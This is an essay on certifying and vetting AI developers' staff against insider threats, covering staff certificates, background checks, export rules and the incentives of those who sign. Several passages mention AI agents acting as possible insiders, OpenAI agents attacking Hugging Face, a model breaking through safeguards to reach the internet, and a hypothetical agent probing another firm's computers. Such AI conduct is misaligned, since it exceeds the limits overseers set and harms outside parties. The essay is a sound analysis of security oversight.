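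Contractors who work inside the training team are fairly easy to include, since the British definition of an employee already covers contractors whose work the firm directs. Outside evaluators do not fit that definition, and the best ones would fit it least, because the more independent an evaluator is, the less the developer directs her work. Extending the definition to cover them would create a worse problem, because the developer could then keep out an evaluator by refusing to certify her.

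It would be better for the evaluator's own organisation to certify her against the same written standard and send the developer the certificate. Relatively few evaluators may have enough access to need one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have "black-box" access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers but cannot inspect its weights. The assessors who are to receive OpenAI's source code and model checkpoints have much deeper access and would need certificates.

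Cloud and data-centre staff usually work for another company, which directs what they do. A technician who replaces a faulty drive might never log in to the developer's systems, so a list of permissions would not include him. Under the SL5 draft, only level 5 staff may enter the protected areas unescorted, and they must always go in pairs. Everyone else, including suppliers and level 4 staff, must have a level 5 escort throughout.

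An escort helps only if she understands what the technician is doing. Chips that prevented the rest of the machine from reading the weights would reduce the need for escorts and certificates. But Thiergart and colleagues report that the chips on sale fall short of what they want, and that manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. For now, the developer would have to require its cloud provider, by contract, to certify the relevant staff.

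A newer problem is that engineers can act through AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. An engineer might direct fifty agents that edit training code. If the permissions belong to the agents' accounts, a search under her name would find nothing unusual, although she can have the code changed by typing an instruction. The list should therefore attribute an agent's permissions to everyone who can instruct it. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third among their security priorities, which suggests that many companies do not yet have these records in good order.

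The number of agents matters as well as their access. An engineer who can check the work of five agents may be unable to check the work of fifty, so a certificate for the smaller job should not automatically cover the larger one. The agents may also misbehave without any instruction from her. Martin and Mercer treat AI systems as possible insiders that vary in trustworthiness, as people do. A staff certificate can record whether the engineer knows how to confine the agents and when to shut them down, but it is not evidence that the agents themselves are trustworthy.

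### How many people this would cover

The number of people who need certificates depends heavily on the definition. The example developer has 3,000 staff and contractors, and all the numbers here are invented. Under a narrow definition, only the 40 people who can move model weights need certificates. A wide definition based on harm raises the total to 400. The table counts each person once, in the first row that fits.

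| What the person can do | People (invented) |
|---|---:|
| Move model weights | 40 |
| Change training data, training code or the code that scores a model's answers | 150 |
| Use models without safeguards, or run tests of dangerous abilities | 60 |
| Approve safety tests or releases, or overrule a control | 30 |
| Control permissions, logs or hardware | 50 |
| Direct AI agents that have any of the access above | 70 |
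| **Total** | **400** |

Suppose a proper assessment takes ten hours of staff time for someone who can move weights and five for anyone else. Suppose also that a quarter of certified people change duties enough each year to need an extra assessment. The narrow definition then requires 50 assessments a year and 500 hours of work. The wide one requires 500 assessments and 2,750 hours, or about 1.6 full-time jobs at 1,700 hours a year. These estimates are probably high, since the FCA expects a yearly renewal to be less detailed than a first assessment and lets firms reuse whatever still applies when someone changes jobs.

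The wide definition therefore adds little more work than one full-time job, which is trivial for a company of this size, but it would strain individual managers. If 40 of them shared the work, each would spend almost nine working days a year on it, and a manager with a launch approaching might start signing without checking. Shortening the assessments for lower-risk roles would be a better response than adopting the narrow definition, which leaves out all 30 people who approve tests and releases or can overrule a control.

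### Shrinking the list on paper

A developer that found certification inconvenient could reduce the number of certified people without reducing anyone's power. Suppose the example developer builds a tool for moving weights and names ten engineers as its custodians. The other 30 lose their direct permissions, and the company removes "moves model weights" from their job descriptions, but the tool automatically approves any request they send. Under the narrow definition, only ten of the original 40 now need a certificate, although all 40 can still get the weights moved.

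The same change could be a real improvement. If the custodians examine each request and refuse the unjustified ones, 30 people have lost a dangerous power and no longer need certificates for it. The job descriptions would be identical in both cases, so an inspector would have to check the tool's log for how many requests came from uncertified people, how many the custodians refused, and how long they took over each one.

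A developer could also weaken the requirements through its definitions. In the SL5 draft, the levels depend on access to "covered models", and the developer sets the capability threshold at which a model becomes covered. It could move people down a level by raising the threshold, without changing anybody's job. Exemptions for temporary cover also create a risk. The FCA generally lets an uncertified person fill in for less than four weeks when a certified colleague is unexpectedly absent, and someone could copy a model or alter a training run in that time.

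The developer would need a dated register of roles to reveal this kind of shrinkage. The register would record each role's grade, the reason for it, the number of people in the role and who approved any change. An inspector could compare it with two records that the company's systems produce anyway: the permissions that people and their agents hold, and the names on test and release approvals. If the number of certified people falls but the number who can get weights moved does not, the company has changed only its paperwork. The inspector should count people rather than certified roles, because the number of roles can fall for purely administrative reasons, as happened when British firms no longer had to certify one person for several overlapping functions.

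*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers' risk reports summarise the background checks for "high-risk roles". It counts a low number of flagged staff as evidence of safety if vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong. But a developer could lower that number, and appear safer, by calling fewer roles high-risk. The reports would therefore also need to state how the company defines high-risk roles, how many people hold them, and how many people in other roles have the same access.

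## Setting the standard and gathering the evidence

Once a developer has listed its certified roles, it needs a written standard for the people who hold them. Two parts of the British test, honesty and competence, need little change. The third, financial soundness, is too narrow, because debt is only one of the things that let an outsider put pressure on an engineer. The test also has no separate heading for whether someone follows safety and security procedures, which may be the most useful thing to know about an employee at an AI company.

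An AI standard for an engineer who maintains training code might have four clauses. She has told the company the truth about anything relevant to her access. She can do the safety-critical parts of her job without supervision. She follows the procedures that apply to her work, or gets permission before departing from them. After reasonable enquiry, the company knows of nothing that would give an outsider a hold over her. A director who approves releases would need a different competence clause, such as that he can tell from a test report when the testing was inadequate.

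The employer would write these clauses and would benefit from keeping them vague. Criteria such as "sound judgement" or "commitment to the mission" would let a manager fail an engineer for being difficult, as engineers who object to a rushed safety test often are. The standard should therefore state that an honest report of a safety problem to the board or a public authority never counts against the person who made it.

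### What the evidence can show

An employer can test honesty by checking particular statements, such as an engineer's claims that she has a doctorate, no outside work and no company of her own. Some of these are easy to check. A deliberate lie is strong evidence against her, much stronger than an interviewer's feeling that she seemed evasive. True answers are weaker evidence in her favour, because they cover only what the company thought to ask. A clean criminal record shows that no court has convicted her, but it doesn't rule out that she is planning a first theft.

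Competence is easier to assess because the company can watch her work. It could give her a simulated training run in which the safety tests start to fail, and see whether she stops the run, whom she tells and whether she saves the logs. Her degree would reveal little about how she would handle this. But the exercise only measures what she can do when she knows she is being watched, and the company also needs to know what she does the rest of the time.

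Work records are the best evidence of that, and they should include how often she asked for access she never used. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers report any time staff disregard security rules, whether or not anyone meant harm. A certification file should also include lapses without ill intent, since most bad habits involve no malice.

These records can mislead a manager who only counts incidents. An engineer who reports her own mistakes will have a longer record than one who hides them, so the file should mark which incidents she reported herself. If she skipped a test because her manager told her to, the file should name the manager, which is awkward if the same manager keeps the file.

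Vulnerability to pressure is the hardest part of the standard to assess fairly. A credit report may show that an engineer is heavily in debt, but most people in debt never steal anything. A foreign government may be able to threaten her parents, but that is not her fault, and no database is likely to record it. The company still cannot ignore such risks, because Martin and Mercer argue that the most dangerous insiders are those whom a hostile state or other capable outside power recruits and directs.

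The engineer knows most about the pressure on her, so the company needs her to talk about it. If she expects to lose her certificate for reporting a threat to her family, she will probably keep quiet, and her secrecy will make the threat more useful to whoever made it. *Risk Reporting* suggests that developers disclose whether they have confidential channels for employees who believe they are being targeted. A certification standard should support such a channel by counting prompt disclosure in the engineer's favour. The company might still move her away from the model weights for a while, but it could do so without calling her unfit.

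### What developers say they do now

The commercial background checks that most technology companies use typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues. These checks cannot identify someone who is open to blackmail over money or has worrying contacts with a foreign intelligence service. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that the firm could profit from their recommendations. But the weakness they describe is clear from what the checks cover.

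The paper also cites North Korean operatives who obtained American technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. A criminal-record check on a stolen identity gives the employer information about the wrong person. Better identity checks would help against this, but they would not have helped against Linwei Ding, another of the paper's examples, because he used his own name.

Developers recognise insiders as a threat in their public frameworks, but this does not show how they vet their staff. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Risk Reporting*, requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". This requirement does not show whether anyone has interviewed the people who can switch those safeguards off.

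Anthropic has been more candid about its limits. In its February 2026 risk report, it put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, one of its tiers of protection, and wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." This admission is more believable than a boast, since the company had little to gain by making it. But it concerns the most capable insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service, and does not show how good Anthropic's ordinary vetting is.

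None of these statements is verified practice. To verify vetting, an outsider would have to choose some people with access to model weights, read their files, and see who made which checks and when. *Risk Reporting* asks only for summaries, counts, and a description of how the company handles worrying behaviour. Even so, it acknowledges that its proposals go beyond current industry practice, particularly on insider threats. It proposes that developers send this material to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could use the details. The public would then have to trust that somebody at the regulator had read it critically.

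American state law makes developers' promises more reliable, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague. California's SB 53, which New York has largely copied, requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their internal use of models. According to *Risk Reporting*, the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, but a developer must comply with whatever it publishes. A company that promises to interview every weight custodian may therefore be in breach if it misses a few, while a company that promises only "appropriate screening" is fairly safe.

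The European Union is more specific. The safety and security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign the Code to state which threat actors, including insiders, their security is meant to stop. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the Code also sets four requirements for dealing with insider threats, starting with background checks on certain employees and contractors. Developers that don't sign must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

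Background checks are vetting rather than certification, and they can range from a ten-minute search of court records to a month of interviews. Two signatories could therefore both run checks and know very different amounts about their staff.

### The SL5 procedure, step by step

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose a much fuller procedure, which they describe as the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of a government clearance. Under the draft, an engineer at the example developer would need the highest of five sensitivity levels before becoming one of the 40 people who can move model weights.

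She would begin by filling in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire that the US government gives to people who need a security clearance. Such questions can be very personal. RAND's guide to government vetting discusses concerns including foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health, police records, finances and personal associations.

The company would then check the applicant's answers on the form against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Staff at every level fill in the form, but at the top two levels the company also interviews the applicant and her references to assess her character and reliability. If it needs her before the vetting is complete, it may give her provisional access with extra controls, such as requiring her to work only beside a fully vetted colleague.

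The company would screen her again after 13 months, compared with 18 months for someone at the lowest level. It would screen her sooner if she moved to a higher-level role or if it found something worrying through monitoring. At the lowest levels, this monitoring consists of periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, while at the highest level the company closely watches what people do on the most restricted systems.

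These intervals are a poor match for a twelve-month certificate. The engineer's first renewal would fall a month before her second screening, so her manager would have to decide on year-old evidence. Moving the screening to the month before the renewal would solve the problem for a little more money.

The intervals are short by government standards. In April 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets the staff of American defence contractors, announced in *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* that it would no longer periodically reinvestigate contractors' national-security personnel. They must submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of eligibility. But the government can check official records between questionnaires, and a private company sees far fewer of those records. More frequent questionnaires make up for only part of the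 difference, because someone who lies on one can repeat the lie 13 months later.

Gekker and colleagues note that false statements in a government investigation can have legal consequences beyond losing the job. An engineer who lies on a private employer's form mainly risks dismissal, which may not deter her if she expects a foreign government to pay her well. Government investigators may also take fingerprints and sometimes use a polygraph, although polygraphs do not reliably detect lies.

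The draft acknowledges this weakness. It calls private-sector vetting "inherently limited" and leaves open whether it can ever be good enough for the draft's purpose without government help. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, apparently a later version of the requirement, calls vetting at the highest levels an active area of research. For now, the draft would reduce reliance on any one person by requiring two people to approve operations on model weights, at least one of them a custodian at the top level. According to the draft, this is particularly important because private vetting may fail against a sophisticated adversary.

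Developers' security staff were involved in the draft, but their employers do not necessarily follow it. The task force wants developers to be able to implement the draft within six months of choosing to do so.

### What the law lets an employer ask

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits how employers may use background reports from outside firms. As Just Security explains, the employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get her written permission, and let her request a copy of the report. If the example developer hired an investigator to interview an engineer's former colleagues, it would probably have to follow these rules.

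Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He thinks companies should not share a counter-intelligence assessment with the candidate. He has a point, because a spy who reads the report will learn which of her contacts the investigators found. But an innocent engineer may need the same report to show that the investigators confused her with someone of the same name. The article suggests that Congress could override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI roles. If it did, engineers in those roles would need another way to correct mistakes.

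Privacy law also restricts what a company may collect about someone after hiring them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether their monitoring is feasible in California or in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans. They also have not settled how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

Discrimination law is a further reason not to copy the government's questionnaire. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 generally forbids employers to treat people worse because of their national origin, although it makes an exception for some jobs with national-security requirements. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical questions before a job offer and during employment. A private form with broad questions about psychiatric treatment could therefore be unlawful and might also discourage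 engineers from seeking treatment. Questions about job-related conduct, such as whether an engineer has ever shared her login details, are easier to defend.

### Nationality and the June 2026 export controls

Some officials would prefer a simpler rule barring foreigners from the most advanced models. The US government briefly imposed something close to this on Anthropic in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to transfer two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any other country or to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees.

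The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, but it could impose similar ones on a future model from any developer. According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

A staff certificate would not have helped Anthropic's foreign engineers, because the licence requirement applied to them regardless of how they had behaved. A foreign engineer with ten years of careful work lost access on the same day as one who had arrived the week before, while American colleagues with poor security habits presumably kept their access.

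Export law already treated foreign employees differently before June. When an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Defence and semiconductor firms have worked under this rule for decades and use written plans that set out who may see what. AI complicates these plans because a model can produce controlled information on request. Companies in other industries log who opened which stored files, but according to an article in Just Security, AI developers should instead log what employees type into an internal model and what it returns.

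Nationality is a poor guide to whether an engineer will steal or leak. It doesn't indicate what she has done, and a hostile government can recruit an American. A planted worker may also not be foreign on paper, as the case of the North Korean operatives shows. A rule based on nationality would also affect a large share of the workforce. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. That figure includes people who have since become citizens and Americans who studied elsewhere, so the share whom export law treats as foreign must be smaller.

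One section of the American rules on defence exports already offers a better test. Under it, nationality alone does not rule out access, and for certain transfers companies look instead for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there, business ties, or continuing contact with the government's agents. A company could ask its American staff about the same things. This test can still be unfair to an engineer who visits her parents in one of those countries every year, but she can explain the visits, and a manager can distinguish them from an undisclosed consulting contract.

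Sometimes the law decides the matter, whatever the manager thinks. Under the defence export rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so a developer may have to keep a Chinese engineer away from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model. The company should record this as a legal restriction, not as a finding that she is unfit. Otherwise a future employer might think the company had doubted her honesty.

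### How well screening predicts misconduct

All this evidence is useful only if it distinguishes people who will cause harm from people who won't, and Martin and Mercer acknowledge that the research behind many personnel-security practices is thin. Thiergart and colleagues quote the American standards agency NIST, which refers to "compelling evidence" that some insider crimes often follow signs of trouble at work, such as continuing resentment and conflicts with colleagues. But a manager assessing a resentful engineer needs to know how many resentful employees never commit a crime, and this finding covers only people who did. Moreover, some employees at an AI company will be in conflict with colleagues because they refused to skip a safety test.

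Other methods are hard to evaluate for similar reasons. Interviewers rarely find out whether they judged a candidate correctly, because rejected candidates go elsewhere and successful thieves go undetected. Integrity tests are questionnaires about attitudes to theft and rule-breaking. If researchers compare the answers with misconduct the same people later admit to, candid people will look bad on both measures and the test will seem to predict better than it does. Even a test that predicted theft by shop staff well might fail to identify an engineer working for a foreign state, who has more reason to prepare her answers.

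Even a good check would produce mostly false alarms when very few people are unfit. Suppose that 2 of the example developer's 400 certified people are unfit, and that a check catches 80% of unfit people and wrongly flags 5% of fit ones. These rates are invented, and a real check would probably do worse. On average, the check would flag 1.6 of the 2 unfit people and 19.9 of the 398 fit ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

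The table shows how this result changes under other assumptions. In the last row, 200 of the 400 people are assumed to be foreign nationals, including both unfit people, which is the most favourable case for a rule based on nationality.

| Assumption | Unfit people flagged | Fit people flagged | Share of flagged people who are unfit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 unfit; 80% caught; 5% false alarms | 1.6 | 19.9 | 7% |
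| The same, with 1% false alarms | 1.6 | 4.0 | 29% |
| The same as the first row, with 20 unfit people | 16.0 | 19.0 | 46% |
| A second, independent check on everyone flagged in the first row | 1.3 | 1.0 | 56% |
| Flag every foreign national | 2.0 | 198.0 | 1% |

A developer that refused a certificate to everyone its check flagged would therefore wrongly refuse about twelve people for each unfit person it stopped. A flag is a good reason to look more closely, but not to end someone's career. A flagged person is about fifteen times as likely to be unfit as an average member of the group, and passing the check lowers the chance that someone is unfit from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 950. But if the check catches or misses each person independently, there is a 36% chance that at least one of the two unfit people will pass.

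The row with 20 unfit people is closer to the situation for checks on conduct. Spies are presumably rare, but engineers who skip required tests may not be, and when a problem is more common, an equally accurate check is far more likely to be right about the people it flags. So a developer with limited time for each assessment would probably learn more from an engineer's work records than from another search of her private life.

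A second check improves the odds that a flagged person is unfit only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If an automated search flags an engineer because she has relatives abroad, and an interviewer then marks her down for the same relatives, the company has counted one fact twice. The second check also clears some of the unfit people the first one flagged, so the two together catch only 64% of those who are unfit.

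Annual renewal also raises the number of false alarms. If the errors were random each year, about 23% of the fit staff, or some 90 people, would be wrongly flagged at least once within five years. If the errors came from fixed facts such as family ties, roughly the same 20 people would face suspicion every year, and many of them might leave. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research and make a company less attractive to the people it most wants to hire. The experts they consulted ranked enhanced background checks tenth among security priorities for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

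A developer could measure its false-alarm rate fairly easily, because nearly everyone it screens is fit and the share of staff it flags is therefore close to that rate. The share of unfit people it catches is much harder to measure. To estimate a catch rate of 80% to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 60 people they knew to be unfit. If 1 in 200 people is unfit, they would have to screen about 12,000 people, or thirty times the certified staff of the example developer. They would also have to let the unfit people keep working to see what those people did.

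A single company could run a narrower test by asking a few trusted volunteers to leave an outside business or a foreign trip off their disclosure forms, without telling the vetting team who they were, and counting how many omissions the team found. The result would measure how well the team detects this kind of lie. If the team found one omission in ten, the company would learn, without waiting for a theft, that a clean form is very weak evidence that someone has nothing to disclose.

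## Deciding on a certificate: how the employer's interests enter

Once the evidence has been gathered, somebody at the company has to read it and either sign the certificate or refuse. British firms have had little official guidance on who this should be. The Banking Standards Board's *Statement of Good Practice 1*, written for the board's member banks and building societies, notes that the regime leaves the details of assessment largely to firms. The board published principles for assessing staff in February 2017 and later drafted separate guidance on the decision itself, which suggests that a bank could find it hard to decide even with a complete file.

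Suppose an engineer at the example developer maintains the training code, and her certificate expires three weeks before the company plans to release a model. Her file shows that she twice switched off the logs during a training run to make it finish sooner, and didn't report it either time. Nobody thinks she is a spy, but the company has to decide whether she may keep changing the code.

### From the manager's proposal to the signature

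The engineer's line manager would first describe her work and recommend a decision. The security team would write a report on her access and the missing logs before seeing his recommendation, so that his opinion could not influence the report. The personnel department would add any earlier warnings and check that the file was complete. The engineer should then see the facts against her and have a chance to answer them, since she may be able to show that a colleague was using her account.

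Whoever signs the certificate should read everything. The engineer's manager should see only the work records and any restrictions the security team wants, because he does not need to know about her debts or her parents' troubles.

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* requires a firm to explain in writing why it refused a certificate, but not why it issued one. Approval is therefore less work, which can bias the decision towards it. An AI developer should require written reasons for approving anyone about whom the manager or the security team has raised a concern.

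The company should decide whether to renew a certificate at least a month before it expires. If the decision is left to the last day, the signatory has to choose between signing and sending the engineer home, and with a release three weeks away most people would sign.

If an executive can informally reverse a decision to refuse a certificate, the rest of the procedure is pointless. Only outside directors should be able to reverse a refusal, and they should have to give their reasons in writing. They should also review any refusal that affects a safety tester, since a manager could use the refusal to get rid of a critic.

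### Who should sign

The line manager is the obvious person to sign, because he knows whether the logs were off for ten minutes or a whole weekend, and whether he had told the employee to hurry. But he would have to finish the model without her if she were taken off the work, and his bonus and his standing with his superiors may depend on finishing it.

The personnel department has less at stake in the release and is used to treating similar cases alike. But it can't judge how serious it is to switch off the logs in a training run, so it would probably ask the manager and write down his answer. It also tries to avoid lawsuits, and an engineer is much more likely to sue over a refusal than over a certificate.

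The security team understands the logs and gets the blame for a theft. Its independence depends on who directs it. OpenAI employees said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next. A president also has to consider products and finances.

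Security staff can also be defensive about their failures. In July 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems, and Stuckey wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. A security team that cleared an engineer last year might be reluctant to hear that it was wrong about her.

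A committee could include a manager from another product, a security officer and a safety researcher, so that no single deadline dominated its decisions. Its members might still defer to the line manager, and each could assume that the others had read the file closely. The work would also take 1,200 hours a year if three members each spent an hour on each of the 400 files. This would fall to 210 hours if the committee reviewed only the 40 people who can move model weights and the 30 who approve tests and releases or can overrule a control.

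OpenAI already has similar bodies for decisions about its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A rule for staff certificates would need to say "must" instead of "may", at least for the most sensitive roles, or the committee might never see the awkward cases.

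An outside board member is the hardest signatory for an executive to pressure, but she knows the engineer least and could not read 400 files properly. Her time is best spent on executives' certificates and disputed refusals.

The example developer should probably have a manager from another part of the company sign most certificates, and send the committee the 70 files that are more sensitive. One named person should be accountable for every signature, including the committee's. The engineer's own manager would supply evidence but not sign.

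### The company's calculation and the public's

A simple model shows how a firm could follow this procedure honestly and still certify someone the public would want it to refuse. Let p be the chance that the engineer causes serious harm before her certificate expires. Lf is the firm's loss if she does, Le is the loss to everyone else, and C is the cost of losing her from the job. A firm that considers only its own money refuses when p × Lf is greater than C. The public would want it to refuse when p × (Lf + Le) is greater than C.

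Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 1%, Lf is $200 million, Le is $2 billion and C is $5 million, mostly from delaying the release. The firm's expected loss is $2 million, which is less than the $5 million cost of refusing, so it certifies her. The public would refuse, because the expected loss is $22 million when harm to others is included. Whenever part of the harm falls on other people, a firm that counts only its own losses will accept some risks that the public would reject.

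With these losses, the firm refuses to certify only people whose chance of causing serious harm is above 2.5%, while the public would refuse anyone above about 0.23%. They disagree only about people between those figures, so firm-run certification could still exclude the most dangerous staff.

A penalty can narrow the gap. Suppose a regulator discovers one in ten cases where the company certified someone who did not meet the standard, and fines it $30 million each time. The expected fine is $3 million, which raises the cost of certifying the engineer to $5 million and leaves the company indifferent between certifying her and refusing. If the regulator discovered only one case in eleven, the company would again prefer to certify her.

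The regulator must also impose the fine for the bad certificate itself. If it waited for a disaster, the fine would apply at most 1% of the time and add only $300,000 to the expected cost. To make the firm take full account of other people's losses, however valuable the employee is, the regulator would need a fine of $200 million at the same rate of discovery.

| Rule | Expected cost to the firm of certifying her | Cost to the firm of refusing | Firm's choice |
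|---|---:|---:|---|
| No fine or liability | $2.0m | $5m | Certify |
| $30m fine for a bad certificate, discovered one time in ten | $5.0m | $5m | Indifferent |
| $30m fine imposed only after serious harm | $2.3m | $5m | Certify |
| Firm pays 15% of other people's losses | $5.0m | $5m | Indifferent |
| $200m fine for a bad certificate, discovered one time in ten | $22.0m | $5m | Refuse |

Suppose the manager will get a $300,000 bonus if the model comes out on time, and that losing the engineer would reduce his chance of getting it from 90% to 40%. Refusing to certify her would then cost him $150,000 on average. If she later caused serious harm, he would lose a job he values at $3 million. At a 1% chance of that, his expected loss is $30,000. He would therefore sign, and would do the same for anyone whose chance of causing serious harm was below 5%, twice the level at which the firm would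 refuse. This gives the company a selfish reason not to let him decide.

A security chief might err in the other direction. If she would pay only $3,000 to avoid the unpleasant week that follows a refusal, and would lose a $3 million job after a disaster, she would refuse anyone whose chance of causing a disaster is above 0.1%. That is stricter than the public would want, because the public also loses something when good engineers can't work.

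Shares give employees a stake in the company's losses but not in anyone else's. OpenAI and Anthropic were both tentatively planning to sell shares to the public as early as the end of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Staff could see a late release as especially expensive just before such a sale. But some staff care about more than money. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% higher chance of surviving the development of AI.

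### What the model leaves out

Liability would make the firm bear some of other people's losses. If courts made it pay 15% of Le, it would be indifferent about the engineer even without a fine. American courts are still working out what AI companies owe people harmed by their products. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. The law firm Hagens Berman reports that a federal judge refused, at least in part, to dismiss its suit over a murder and suicide that it blames on ChatGPT. Both suits concern a product sold to the public. Someone harmed through the misuse of a stolen model might find it harder to prove that a careless certificate caused the harm.

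Liability has two further weaknesses. A company can't pay out more than it has, so it would bear a smaller share of the losses from a very large disaster than from a moderate one. The threat of liability may also stop managers from writing down their doubts, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use a note that the engineer "probably should not have this access."

Reputation can push the decision either way. Customers may leave a company whose engineer caused a disaster, which raises Lf if somebody traces the disaster to the company. But news that a leading researcher has failed certification could embarrass the company, which raises C.

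The model also assumes that the firm knows p, but nobody does, and the people estimating it often have reasons to prefer a low number. Even an honest estimate can be too low. Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. If OpenAI could underestimate models that it tests constantly, its managers could presumably underestimate p for an engineer.

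If the firm refuses her a certificate and she takes her skills to a competitor, the public may lose much less than the firm does. But the competitor may give her the same access, and the refusal would then only have moved the risk to another firm. The value of a refusal therefore depends partly on how the next employer assesses her.

Finally, a company could issue a restricted certificate, which lets the engineer keep working but requires a colleague to approve her changes to the training code and the logs. Suppose this costs $500,000 in lost time and reduces p from 1% to 0.2%. The firm's expected cost falls from $2 million to $900,000, so it would want the restriction even if it ignored the public's losses. The combined expected cost to the firm and the public falls from $22 million to $4.9 million, slightly less than the cost of refusing her. A restricted certificate could settle many disputes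 like this one, as long as the colleague actually reads the changes.

### Where the interests meet

The firm and the public want nearly the same thing when an employee steals the firm's secrets. A company has little reason to keep a known thief, even a talented one, so C is close to zero. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* recounts that Google learned in December 2023 that Linwei Ding had uploaded files, and that an internal investigator confronted him. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. Google later told the Associated Press that it had "quickly referred the case to law enforcement", according to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024).

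OpenAI acted quickly too. It found the recording device on 30 September 2026, about two days after someone installed it, and used its own AI models to identify a suspect, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. It then dismissed him and went to the FBI. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character", according to Mint. Whether or not he is guilty, nothing in the company's response suggests that it wanted to protect a useful engineer.

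Both companies were responding to something they had already found. Deciding whether to prevent a theft is different, because restrictions slow down hundreds of honest people every day to stop a thief who may not exist. The firm does have an interest in preventing theft, but it weighs the delay only against its own loss.

### Where they part

The company's interests differ most from the public's when the employee is a star researcher and a deadline is near. Suppose the person who switched off the logs were the chief designer of the new model, and that losing him would cost $15 million. Even with the $30 million fine, the company's expected loss from certifying him would be only $5 million, so it would certify him. The public would still want a refusal, because its expected loss from certifying him would be $22 million.

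An account from two OpenAI employees suggests that deadlines affect how executives respond to warnings. Months before the Hugging Face attack, they emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. DT Next reports that the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. A spokesman said OpenAI took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. More monitoring might not have prevented the attack, and the emails did not concern anybody's fitness. But an executive who puts the release date ahead of a warning about a test may well do the same with a warning about a researcher.

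A second kind of conflict arises if an executive ordered the shortcut. Suppose a vice-president told the engineer to switch off the logs. The certifier can't judge her fairly without also judging him, and he may control the certifier's budget. The easiest course for the company is to forgive them both, and the next easiest is to blame only her. Outside directors should therefore decide on both certificates together.

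The company may also want to avoid a refusal that would expose an incident. Suppose that while the logs were off, an AI agent reached the internet and probed another firm's computers. If the company refuses to renew the engineer's certificate, it has to write down why, and its lawyers may then have to consider whether to tell a regulator or investors. Renewing it avoids creating that document. C now includes the harm that disclosure would do to the company, although the public would benefit from the disclosure. A developer could remove this motive by requiring staff to report the incident before anyone considers the certificate, since a refusal would then reveal nothing new.

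Companies sometimes report their own safety failures. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had broken through new safeguards to reach the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases nobody had noticed. Officials were already examining the Hugging Face attack by then, so staying silent would have been risky for the company.

### The warnings at OpenAI

The best available evidence of how a developer treats the risk of theft is *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV in November 2026. Five people familiar with OpenAI said that staff had been raising security concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of these employees concluded that management was more interested in keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than in security.

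The sources complained that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. If OpenAI had certified an engineer for one project, she could have seen far more than her certificate covered. Three people also said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the isolated environments in which researchers test new models.

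OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and foreign states. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the main repository does not contain the model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The reply substantially addresses concerns about the weights, whose theft could do the most harm. It does less to address the complaint about past reviews, because regular reviews now don't rule out years of earlier neglect.

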